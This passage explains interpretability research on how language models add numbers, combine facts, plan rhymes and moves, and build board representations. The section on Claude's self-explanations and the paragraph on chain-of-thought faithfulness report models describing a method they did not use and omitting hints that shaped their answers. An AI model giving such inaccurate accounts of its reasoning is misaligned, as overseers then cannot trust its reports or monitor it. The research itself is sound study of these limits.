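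Each neuron follows a heuristic, and several heuristics together can single out one answer. Suppose one neuron supports results from 150 to 180, another supports results from 140 to 160, and a third supports every number ending in 8. Only 158 gets support from all three. If each neuron adds 2 to the scores it supports and all other scores are zero, the probability of 158 is only 14% among the numbers from 0 to 999. If each adds 5, the probability is 91%. A model therefore needs either strong rules or many weak ones that overlap to give one answer a high probability.

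The researchers assigned a neuron to a type of heuristic if there was enough overlap between the problems that activated the neuron most strongly and the problems the heuristic should cover. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. As the researchers acknowledge, they chose the types themselves after looking at the plots, so the labels may miss distinctions that affect the network's computation.

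Ablation provides stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of heuristic, accuracy on problems that matched it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. The remaining accuracy is consistent with a collection of overlapping rules, because other neurons still support the right answer. In a second test, switching off neurons from several heuristics that matched a particular problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not match.

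The account explains errors less well. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so the errors don't seem to come from too few rules applying. Nikankin and colleagues attribute them to the neurons' weaker combined support for the correct answer, but that support was only slightly lower on the failed problems, so the difference probably leaves much unexplained.

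They also traced how the rules develop, using saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training. The earliest copy that did arithmetic well came from step 23,000 of 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons appeared gradually. In the earlier copies, neurons that stayed in the final set already accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage. They found no sign that the model switched methods, as happens in grokking, though the analysis can't rule out a different method before step 23,000.

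### Rules or rotations

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models add with a version of the rotation algorithm that small networks learn for modular addition. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These models represent a number in a form that resembles a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps.

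In 36 + 59, for example, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn on the circle that repeats every 10 steps, and 59 is at 0.9. These add up to 1.5 turns, which ends at the same place as half a turn, so the last digit is 5. On the circle that repeats every 100 steps, the two numbers add up to 0.36 + 0.59 = 0.95 of a turn, which is the position of 95.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a problem and patched in a representation of the original number. Patching in the complete internal values raised the original answer's score by up to 8.34. A helix described by nine quantities raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. They also found that a helix for the sum appears at the last position, where the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build it and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

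Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs perform the crucial step of combining the two helices into one, although they suspect the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as in modular addition. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. On some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix captured less of what the model used than a general-purpose summary of the same size.

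The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that reads the circle of 10 and becomes active only near one point on it would look like a rule for numbers with a particular last digit. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features play a part but consider them an incomplete explanation. The accounts differ mainly on whether the network forms a single representation of the sum before its neurons select an answer. The patching results support a single representation for two-digit addition, while the evidence for separate rules covers four operations and larger numbers. Both studies used models that read a whole number as one token, and a model that reads digits separately would need additional steps.

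### What Claude did and what it wrote

A third study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model, replacing its neurons with 30 million *features*, which are active less often and easier to interpret. They used the copy to map how features influence one another, then tested the main connections by changing the corresponding values in the original model.

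"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found two parallel paths that a model uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the sum by combining a number near 36 with one near 60 to get about 92. The other uses a memorised rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This resembles the bag of heuristics, with one rule for the range and another for the last digit, but the same information could also be represented as positions on circles with periods of 100 and 10.

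The model applies the narrow last-digit rule in a wide range of situations beyond arithmetic problems. For example, the same feature was active when the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of citations. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, and adding 36 gives a year that ends in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

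When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But their trace of that conversation showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to calculate through a separate process.

This is why we can't tell which rule a model uses from its own explanation. A model that carried the 1 and a model that combined an estimate with a last digit could both have learned to write the same explanation, so asking the model is a poor conflict test. The explanation may still be partly true, since the model did look up the last digit of 6 + 9, but we need other evidence to identify the true part.

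The reasoning a model writes before its answer can also leave out important causes of that answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review experiments in which researchers inserted an answer into the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note an objection that such tests can overstate the problem. They recommend still using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but checking it separately before treating it as an explanation.

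### Skipping the middle step

Many questions require a model to combine two facts. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first identify Texas and then recall its capital. It could also use a shortcut, a direct association between Dallas and Austin that gives the right answer without using Texas. If Texas moved its capital and someone updated only that fact in the model, the shortcut might still produce "Austin".

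Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test the two-step route, they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, taken from a question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Its internal representation of the state therefore influenced the answer, even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas and the model had a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

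The first systematic evidence was more mixed. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested whether the prompt made the model recall Stevie Wonder internally, and whether strengthening this recall made it use its stored information about his mother. For some kinds of relation, they found both steps in more than 80% of prompts, but overall the evidence was strong only for the first step. Only the first step improved with model size.

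*Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three after researchers removed questions that models could answer by direct association. On the remaining questions, models tended to represent the intermediate fact internally when they answered correctly. The comparison may exaggerate the role of these shortcuts if the removed questions also concerned better-known people and places.

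Training on invented facts avoids this difficulty, because no earlier text can link the start of the question to its answer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could succeed when one of the facts was real. A model that had only memorised complete question-and-answer pairs would fail in both cases, so models can sometimes do the second step, but apparently not with two facts they have only just learned.

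More recent models do better. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on new combinations of familiar facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age when he died. Without any written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro, released in 2025, correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. These scores don't show how the models found the answers, but the models are unlikely to have memorised so many unusual combinations.

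A network that combines several facts may not retrieve them in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-J and Llama3-8B on questions with up to four steps. Their main method copies an internal value into a different prompt, where the model generates text describing what the value represents. On four-step questions in Llama3-8B, the final answer could first be read at layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate fact only at layer 5.6. A network that completed each step before starting the next would produce the opposite order. The effect did not appear in two-step questions, which may be why earlier studies missed it.

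The researchers interpret the early answer as a kind of intuition, which later layers combine with other recalled facts. Their interventions suggest that the early answer influences the final choice, especially in weaker models and on longer questions. But it is far from sufficient, since Llama3-8B correctly answered only 59% of two-step questions and 41% of three-step and four-step ones even when it could produce each fact separately.

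Training affects whether a network learns to use the intermediate step. Pan and colleagues describe small transformers that first memorised combinations of facts and only much later learned to derive them, as in grokking. The transformers learned to do this faster when the training data had a higher ratio of derived facts to basic ones. Smaller initial weights and stronger weight decay also favoured the general rule, as weight decay does in modular addition.

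### Planning several moves ahead

When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poems, it represents possible rhyme words before it reaches them, which a network relying only on local associations should not need to do. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. They found such planning features in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features.

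Board games allow a clearer test, since a program can calculate which future moves are best. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The program normally combines this network with an explicit search, but they used the network alone. They chose positions in which the best first move depends on what the player can do on their next turn.

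For the causal test, the researchers made a small change to the position that altered the best move, then patched internal values from the altered position into the original one. The network stores separate values for each square, so they could patch one square at a time. Patching the destination square of the player's second move had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. Some attention heads also carried information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple classifier could predict the player's second move from the internal values with 92% accuracy.

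These results are hard to explain if the network only matches the current position to a good move. But they don't show that it compares many possible lines, as a conventional chess program does. The researchers selected positions that require looking ahead, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game.

The evidence for planning is more detailed in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a recurrent network that had learned the game from rewards alone. For each square, they could read from the network's memory a prediction of which way the agent would step onto it and which way it would push a box off it. Together these predictions formed a route, which often improved when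 the agent had extra time before its first move.

The researchers then edited the memory to represent a longer route. The agent usually followed it, although a shorter one was available. This is strong evidence that the stored route guides the agent's actions and is not a by-product of them.

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network of the same type and worked out much of how it plans. Some of its channels (grids with one value per square) represent moving in a particular direction. Small sets of weights extend a route from one square to the next, both forwards from a box and backwards from a target. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Changing the values in these channels changed the agent's moves, which confirmed that the network used them.

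A network can therefore plan using simple rules. Extending a route by one square is a local rule that takes few weights to store, and the network produces a long plan by applying it repeatedly. Extra computation makes the plan more elaborate without changing the network's description length.

### A board built from local rules

The same distinction helps with a dispute about networks that play Othello, a board game in which each move flips some of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from random legal games. The lists didn't show the board, but the network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. They could read the contents of each square from the network's internal values. When they edited these values as if a disc had changed colour, the network predicted moves that were legal on the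 altered board.

This suggested that the network had learned a model of the board instead of surface patterns in the lists. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 report by other researchers, examined how the network computes the state of the board and found many independent rules that each cover a small area. For example, one rule might be that if a move is made on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, certain discs in the row have flipped. The researchers could not rule out a more compact algorithm alongside these rules, but they thought it unlikely.

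Both findings can be true. The first shows that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves, while the second concerns how it constructs the representation. A true board model built from local rules would still be fragile if some arrangements of discs were too rare in training for the network to learn the rules for them. Moves from random games can't fully test this, so researchers would need unusual positions where the known local rules give the wrong board.

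Nikankin and colleagues consider the arithmetic result more surprising than the board-game result. They argue that local rules are enough to predict legal moves on a small board, but that no single heuristic is likely to work for all sums.

### Is a bag of rules simple?

A collection of such simple rules may still be complex. A rule that supports results between 150 and 180 has two endpoints, which take about 20 bits to store if each can be any number up to 1,000. At that rate, 3,200 rules take 64,000 bits. The school method for addition takes roughly 500 bits, which cover a few instructions and a table of 100 digit pairs, with about 5 bits for each result and its carry. Storing the answer to each of the about 500,000 sums with a total of up to 1,000 would take about 5 million bits.

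| Method | Rough description length |
| --- | --- |
| School method | 500 bits, plus instructions |
| 3,200 narrow rules | 64,000 bits |
| Stored answers | 5 million bits |

On this estimate, the bag of heuristics is over a hundred times as long as the algorithm it replaces, but still much shorter than a list of answers. The true figure could be lower, because many neurons follow similar rules, or higher, because the estimate doesn't include how strongly each rule supports each answer. The heuristics, the algorithm and the list all have the same policy complexity if they give the same answers.

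Training could favor the bag of rules because it runs quickly, even though it takes longer to describe than the school method. The school method works through the digits in sequence and has to pass on a carry, while thousands of neurons can apply their rules at once. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token, so it may be easier to use many rules in parallel than a short procedure with several steps.

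A set of heuristics may also be easier to learn than a procedure that uses carrying. A single rule about ranges or last digits already improves some predictions, so gradient descent can add rules one at a time, whereas carrying is useful only in combination with the rest of the procedure. The heuristics in Pythia grew gradually, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The overlap between rules could further reduce their complexity, as measured by the local learning coefficient, though nobody has estimated it for these arithmetic circuits. Switching off one type of heuristic usually left the answer right, so small errors in any one rule should matter little. As with the error-correcting program described earlier, a longer solution can tolerate less precise weights. Nikankin and colleagues leave open whether stronger regularisation would lead language models to learn a more general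 method.

### Networks with few connections

Rules are hard to trace partly because each neuron in an ordinary network has thousands of connections and often serves several purposes. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfactory explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then their maps left out much of the computation. Researchers can instead train a network that is easier to read from the start.

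In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as many of the remaining parts as they could while keeping the model able to do the task. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

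One circuit determines whether text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes the two kinds. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. The researchers could follow every step and confirm by ablation that the circuit was necessary and sufficient for the task.

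Another circuit uses a heuristic to track how deeply a list is nested. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and the network treats a high average as a sign of deeper nesting. But the average also falls as the text gets longer, even if the number of open brackets stays the same. The researchers correctly predicted from the circuit that long lists would mislead the network. Researchers who can read a circuit can design a conflict test without first guessing the rule from behaviour.

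Forcing weights to zero is close to penalizing description length. It does not reduce the resources needed to run the network, because current hardware is much less efficient with scattered connections. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, fewer non-zero weights made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The models that do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics have billions.
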